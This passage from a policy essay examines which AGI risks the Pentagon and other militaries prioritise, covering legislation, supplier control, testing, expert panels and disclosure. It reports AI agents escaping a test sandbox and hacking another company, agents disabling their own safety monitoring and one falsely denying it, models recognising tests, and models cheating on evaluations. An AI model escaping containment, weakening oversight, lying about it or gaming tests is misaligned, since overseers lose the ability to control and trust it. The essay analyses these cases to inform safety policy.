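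Ukrainian soldiers could get drones without waiting for the General Staff to change its mind. The Wilson Center's *What Wedding Drones over Ukraine Can Tell Us about the War* describes about 80 officially approved types of drone alongside a huge unofficial supply, including Mavics that donors bought for about $3,000 each. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) credit a network of soldiers, volunteers, charities and drone schools. Euromaidan Press's *Our state became further from victory* reports that one volunteer fund had bought 286,566 first-person-view drones by July 2026. The state then joined in, and OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, attributes the drone industry's growth partly to government grants and purchases. It reports that the industry's revenue rose from 44 billion hryvnias in 2023 to as much as 100 billion in 2024.

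Front-line demand also affected which AI risks Ukrainians worked on. To counter jamming, companies developed software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need about seven drones to reach one target without the software and fewer than two with it. Soldiers notice that difference within days, but they are much less likely to notice a small chance of escalation or a hidden flaw in a model's training, so demand from the front may do little to get those risks addressed.

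Ukraine's president can still overrule both the generals and the reformers. On July 15, 2026, Volodymyr Zelenskyy dismissed his defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had held the job for six months, according to Army Technology. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that Fedorov had championed drones and clashed with the traditional military establishment. The air force's deputy commander resigned, warning that the dismissal would weaken air defense, according to PBS. Officers were evidently divided, so the dispute was not simply between civilians and the military.

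### Secrecy and imitation

The evidence from these countries is too uneven to rank them. Chinese officers write under censorship, and Nouwens concludes that open sources can't establish how far the PLA has integrated AI. The Israeli account depends on anonymous officers whom the military contradicts. Britain publishes committee reports but much less about individual weapons, and Ukrainian officials are defending their reputations during a war. A risk may look neglected in China only because nobody is allowed to write about it, or well covered in Britain only because Parliament discusses it publicly.

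None of these accounts describes a service that assigned staff to work on misalignment. This somewhat supports the prediction about risks that no office owns, but the same result could occur in every country because engineers find misalignment hard to measure.

Militaries also copy one another. South Korea modeled its plans for a defense AI center on American and British offices, and Chinese planners follow American programs closely. If several militaries neglect the same risk, they may be imitating the Pentagon's plans rather than acting on similar organizational interests. Comparing programs that a country began before it adopted American plans with those it began afterward would help distinguish these explanations.

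## What the evidence implies for AGI safety priorities

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or exceed people across most intellectual work. A military might use the same model to plan operations, write software and manage supplies, so one flaw could affect all three at once. American officials have begun to write AGI into defense laws and plans, so researchers can already check which of its dangers those officials are addressing.

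### The expected order

Theories of bureaucratic politics imply that a military will work on some AGI risks well before others. The order below is an inference from the five predictions.

| AGI risk | Why an office would or wouldn't take it up | Expected attention |
|---|---|---|
| A rival gets AGI first | It threatens core missions and supports requests for money | Early |
| Theft of models | It gives cyber and counterintelligence offices more work | Early |
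| Supplier control | Commanders dislike needing a company's permission | Early |
| Mission failure | The service's own troops and reputation suffer | Early |
| Misalignment | No office is responsible for it | Late |
| Deceptive behavior in tests | It casts doubt on results that programs need to win approval | Late |
| Loss of control | The remedies limit what an agent can reach and how fast it acts | Late |

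A model behaves deceptively in tests when it recognizes a test and behaves better than it would in real use. Mission failure is the least certain of the early risks, because the Army sent Patriot batteries to war with a fault that its own tests had found.

Militaries could arrive at the same order of priorities without self-interest. They have centuries of experience with rivals and thieves, and almost none with software that pursues its own aims. In a talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, former Pentagon AI official Mark Beall described two races, calling the contest with China "the race we understand" and the race to AGI "alien to our strategic thinking". His explanation is closer to Lynn Eden's concept of organizational frames than to one based on budget fights.

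### The AI Futures Steering Committee

In December 2025, the U.S. Congress ordered the Pentagon to prepare for AGI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defense law, requires the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead it, and the second-ranking officer of each service is a member. The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. Its mandate ends on December 31, 2027.

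Two of the committee's six duties are to assess how adversaries might develop and use advanced AI and to work out defenses. The other four are to forecast the technology, study its effects on commanders, and write a policy and a strategy for adopting it while limiting its risks. The strategy has to cover people's ability to override AI, so loss of control is clearly within the mandate. Misalignment does not appear by name, though "risk mitigation" could include it.

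This counts somewhat against the expected sequence, because Congress assigned the subject to senior officers before the most serious agent incidents became public. But the assignment came from outside the services, as the theories predict for a risk that no office is responsible for. The original Senate bill named the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee.

The committee's leaders also run the new board that directs money toward the forces' main operational problems, so they could fund work on misalignment much faster than most advisory groups could. It is unclear whether they will try. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the law gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. They worry that busy principals will send subordinates, who may write a report that satisfies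 Congress but postpones the hard disagreements. As of June 30, 2026, no public document indicated whether the committee existed or had met. The law did not require an announcement, so this is only weak evidence of neglect.

Members of Congress have mostly asked about China. In a March 2026 letter, Senator Jim Banks suggested six topics for the committee, all framed around Chinese AI (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). One was whether AI might rapidly improve itself, which safety researchers also worry about. Banks wanted to know whether this could give one country a lasting lead and how to detect China approaching it.

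*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), proposed in the House that June, has a similar emphasis. It would create an AGI Preparedness Initiative in the Pentagon's AI office, with a permanent, dedicated group to track China's progress and a classified research program on countermeasures. Alignment, by contrast, comes up in the qualifications for staff and in a course for generals and admirals, though the amendment does call for war games about AGI crises and for definitions that cover models' autonomy and capacity for deception.

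Neither Banks nor Harrigan had a service's budget to protect. Their proposals suggest that the priority given to rivals comes at least partly from national politics or a sincere view of the threat, and that it would persist even if the services stopped competing.

### Theft and supplier control

The US government already has an office working on model theft. According to Lawfare, section 6601 of the same law directs the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states. The center predates this task, and an earlier law had given it a permanent legal basis.

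In June, the president issued an order on suppliers' control over military AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum describes an instruction to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that American forces depend on. The Anthropic dispute had made this risk vivid to the Pentagon's leaders, and the concern is legitimate, since troops could die if a company switched off a tool during a battle.

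Requiring Pentagon approval for changes to the military's AI models could make misalignment harder to fix. If a developer learns from its other customers that a model has started to conceal mistakes, it may want to correct or withdraw the model everywhere within hours, but the military's copies would have to wait for approval. The Pentagon could reduce this danger by naming an official who can approve emergency changes at any hour, and by agreeing beforehand on what counts as an emergency.

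### The Super Intelligence Office

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" as far as the law permits. In November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The department said existing programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue.

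Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but Trump's order applies "super intelligence" to everything the law already defined as AI. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. The president imposed the change on the whole government, so it is poor evidence of what the Pentagon itself cares about. The change may also make it hard for outsiders to tell how much of a future budget request is preparation for AGI, because a request for "super intelligence" could consist entirely of chatbots and image-sorting software.

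### Why misalignment needs its own tests

The Pentagon already tests whether its software works. *Off Target*, a March 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that misalignment needs separate attention because it responds differently to gains in capability. A more capable model usually makes fewer mistakes, but if it has learned the wrong objective, more capability only makes it better at pursuing that objective.

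A wrong objective can also produce the right behavior in every test. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on obstacle courses in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. The agent seemed to have learned to fetch the coin, but when the researchers moved it, the agent still went to the right-hand end. War produces many situations that nobody rehearsed, so a military may be more likely than a business to discover such a mistake in the field.

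Tests become much less informative if a model recognizes them. In some of Anthropic's 2025 tests for misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 percent of the time, compared with under 10 percent for its predecessor. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5 percent of real tasks, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes one test in ten, testers need to run about 65 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once. If it recognizes eight in ten, they need about 300.

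CNAS calls the Pentagon's urgency to adopt AI appropriate. It argues that a lack of trust will soon limit the use of military AI more than a lack of ability does, so work on alignment would let commanders use AI for more. This is a shrewd way to present alignment to people who value performance. The paper received funding from Coefficient Giving, a large supporter of AI safety research, but its main technical examples come from published experiments. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, on software that advises commanders, also lists misalignment separately from enemy tampering.

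The word "alignment" may itself be an obstacle. According to CNAS, the Pentagon AI office's glossary defines it as a measure of whether models "represent human preferences or values". An official who knows that definition and has read the January strategy's attack on "ideological 'tuning'" might see alignment as a political dispute rather than a question of whether an agent will do what its commander intended.

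### The agent incidents

In March 2026, CNAS wrote that researchers had seen worse misalignment in experiments than in real use. But on July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked another company.

CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested models' hacking skills without giving them internet access. The models looked for unknown software flaws and used them to move through OpenAI's network until they reached a computer that was online. They inferred that the test answers were stored at Hugging Face, a public repository for AI models and data, and broke in with stolen passwords and more unknown flaws. No person directed this. OpenAI apparently did not know about it until about a week later, when Hugging Face publicly described the intrusion. The damage was limited, and Hugging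 Face revoked the stolen credentials.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it had told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. In October, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), OpenAI said that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied it.

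These incidents make it hard to argue that misalignment is hypothetical, but they don't establish how often it would occur in a military system. Most of them took place in tests that asked models to hack, so breaking into systems was close to the assigned task. Anthropic's cases also began with a human mistake. The best evidence on frequency comes from other evaluations that CNAS cites. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, found cheating in at least one in six successful completions of its hardest tasks, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that every leading model it tested cheated or tried to. An official could still honestly doubt that an agent that orders spare parts would behave this way, but that is a reason to fund a test of the agent rather than ignore the question.

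Many national security professionals were worried before any of these disclosures. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners, most of whom had worked for the US government. The survey closed on July 15, six days before OpenAI's announcement. About 72 percent placed misuse by adversaries among the three greatest AI threats to the country, while 39 percent included the risk that people would gradually cede agency to AI. Yet 87 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years.

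The survey suggests that people inside the system recognize the risk of losing control of AI, so ignorance is a weaker explanation for its neglect. But the researchers recruited through professional networks, 85 percent of respondents worked on AI risks or opportunities, and the project had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. People who had never thought about the risk were probably less likely to take part. About half of the respondents with government experience had served in the Defense Department, so comparing their rankings with those of former diplomats would help test whether organizational interests affect how people rank risks.

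If lack of evidence had been the main cause of neglect, attention should have risen after July. It did rise in the White House, which was working with companies on secret safety measures by early August (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). In late September the administration announced an accord with AI developers, and the vice president stressed its preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump then named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which has no authority in law (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

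The Pentagon's most visible steps that fall were a new name for its AI office and plans for a command for autonomous warfare. This fits the expected order, but it is too early to be confident because military budgets take more than two years to prepare and some of the secret measures may involve the armed forces.

### Disagreements about the larger danger

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, warned in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that militaries would lose control of some of what they build. He argued that technological superiority is not the same as security. Complex new systems bring accidents, unexpected interactions and opportunities for sabotage, and keeping a person in the decision process is not enough to prevent them. A country can also suffer from its rival's accident, so he wanted rivals to plan together for such failures.

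By Danzig's argument, even a military whose services cooperated perfectly would face the same danger if it raced to field systems it did not understand. This challenges explanations based on organizational interests, because removing those interests would leave much of the risk in place. The argument also implies that an American safety office could address only part of the risk, since it could not inspect Chinese models.

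Engineers who build nuclear plants or aircraft have to meet established limits on how likely a dangerous failure may be. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies' and safety groups' talk of an arms race and of speculative "existential" risks has helped replace such limits with vaguer standards that companies largely set themselves. They say this makes it easier to rush unreliable models into military use, and they want these models to meet the same kind of standards as other safety-critical systems.

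Some of the evidence supports them. Banks and Harrigan both used the prospect of AGI to argue for closer attention to China, and Harrigan's amendment would have the Pentagon assess the value of building AGI itself. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that under the September accord, the government may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. But the Pentagon's January strategy cited only the race to justify speed, so deployment probably would have been rushed even without talk of existential risk.

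Khlaaf and West agree with misalignment researchers more than their language suggests, since both groups want independent testing before deployment. They would disagree about what a small testing staff should prioritize. Ordinary unreliability has already killed people, as in the Patriot shootdowns, so there is a strong case for testing for it first. But ordinary tests would not catch a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test, so at least some of the staff should look for this behavior.

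Others think falling behind is the larger danger. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that American military staffs still follow a 200-year-old model and are too slow for a war in which AI agents act in milliseconds. It recommends smaller staffs that rely on AI, partly because China plans to disrupt American decision networks. If China could gain a decisive advantage from a lead of a few months, long safety reviews could be a serious mistake.

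This argument is much stronger for AI that does what its operators want. A country that reaches AGI first and can't control it has not gained the advantage it was racing for. The value of speed therefore depends on the chance of losing control, and experts disagree widely about that chance. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the median estimate for the next ten years was 33 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. Careful planners at opposite ends of that range could want opposite policies.

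### Expert panels

Outside panels have done best when they had access to classified data and a sponsor who wanted an answer. The Drell panel on nuclear weapons safety had both, and the Navy then adopted a cheap remedy but rejected an expensive one. The Pentagon might respond similarly to an AGI panel, agreeing to record everything an agent does, which barely slows the agent down, but refusing to restrict which networks it can reach.

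A panel on AGI would need training records and incident logs that belong to companies, and many of the best-qualified experts work for those companies or own shares in them. The panel would also have to work quickly. A warhead design lasts for decades, but the Pentagon wants new AI models within 30 days of their release, so a panel that took a year would be reviewing software that troops had stopped using. A permanent panel would cope better. CNAS suggests clearing experts in advance so that the government can call on them in a crisis, and the panel's members could come from the same list.

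The steering committee is a poor substitute for such a panel because most of its members help run the organizations whose plans they would judge. The law also does not name the head of the independent test office as a member.

### Legal mandates

Writing a testing requirement into law has become more valuable now that a Pentagon board can waive any testing rule that isn't in a statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying the department now treats barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks". The independent test office survived the 2025 cuts, probably in large part because Congress had established it by law.

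Congress has also ordered assessments of the Pentagon's AI models, in section 1533 of the 2026 law. Outside pressure may have mattered, since ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* says the advocacy group helped the provision survive negotiations between the House and Senate. Basumallik and colleagues find several weaknesses in the provision. The assessment framework isn't due until June 2027, and the assessments aren't due until January 2028. They have to cover only "major" systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year, so an agent that 50 war planners use might never get an assessment. Systems still in research or testing are also exempt, and OpenAI's models were still in testing when they escaped.

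Mandates work better when they come with funding. Basumallik and colleagues mention the Nunn-Lugar program, which paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. It began as a proposed amendment to the annual defense law, and Congress later expanded it. Congress could do something similar for AGI by paying for the assessments and withholding a system's funds until the system passes.

The larger difficulty is that these laws bind the Pentagon, while misalignment usually starts in a company's training process. The Pentagon can make demands as a customer, but it isn't a very big one. Its 2025 contracts with four AI companies were worth up to $800 million, about 0.1% of the more than $700 billion that leading US companies are projected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. The companies may value the prestige and access more than the money. Still, rules that apply to every developer would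 probably change how companies train their models more than military contracts would.

### Public disclosure

Publicity has often prompted quick action, as it seems to have done with the Air Force's SRAM-A missile. After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, a House subcommittee requested a briefing and state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter warning that development might outpace people's ability to control the systems.

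Disclosure is least reliable for incidents that harm nobody outside the organization. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, in effect told CNAS's readers that companies are under more pressure to reveal incidents that hurt third parties than ones they contain themselves. Militaries also have secrecy laws, so if an agent on a classified network copied itself to another machine, the public might never find out. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, would require companies to disclose significant incidents. A military version could require the armed forces to send classified reports to the armed services committees.

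Reporting can also backfire. If the Pentagon drops the supplier that reports the most incidents, the others will learn to look less hard for them. CNAS's March paper describes a similar problem with the models themselves. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes reveals an intention to deceive. If buyers reject any model whose reasoning contains such passages, developers may train the model to stop writing them without removing the deceptive behavior. Buyers should therefore penalize hiding a problem more than disclosing it.

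### Rivals

Competition between services helped produce the Polaris submarine missile, but a service that solved misalignment would gain no mission. Officials could create a more useful rivalry by having each service attack another's AI agents in exercises. A Navy team that got an Army agent to conceal a failed delivery would gain prestige, and the Army would learn of a weakness that its own testers had little reason to look for. CNAS proposes a related exercise in which a team plays a misaligned model, with the same access to email and code, and tries to do damage without being caught. Such exercises would have a modest cost and would not slow down the agents in service.

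Rivalry between companies may matter more than rivalry between services. CNAS advises agencies to buy from at least two independent developers, so that one company's model can check another's. A company also has a commercial reason to expose its competitor's flaws. But competitors use similar training methods, and the UK institute found cheating in every leading model it tested, so two models with the same flaw could approve each other's work.

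### An office with money and authority

Past offices with their own budgets have had mixed results. The office that built the Atlas missile succeeded, while the Defense Airborne Reconnaissance Office soon closed. An AGI safety office would have a harder time than either, because it would produce no weapon and would succeed by preventing accidents, which is harder to demonstrate.

One alternative is to fund expertise outside the Pentagon. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main technical group for evaluating advanced AI, has about $10 million a year, while its British counterpart has about $88 million. Independent analyses recommend $59 million to $100 million for the center. Even $100 million would be less than 0.2 percent of the Pentagon's AI request for fiscal 2027. The center does not depend on a military service for its budget, but it can't stop a military program,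 and it would need access to classified systems to test them properly.

Another option is to make the offices that handle insider threats responsible for misalignment. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model inside an agency can look much like a disloyal employee, and that the government could adapt its existing measures, such as continuous monitoring, to AI models. This option fits the theories well because these offices already do similar work and have staff and legal authority.

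The comparison with a disloyal employee has limits. Insider-threat staff know how to look for debts, grudges and foreign contacts, none of which a model has. A single model may also do thousands of jobs at once, so suspending it could halt much of a headquarters' work. Commanders would resist that far more than suspending one analyst's access. They would have less reason to resist if they kept a second supplier's model ready and practiced working without the first.
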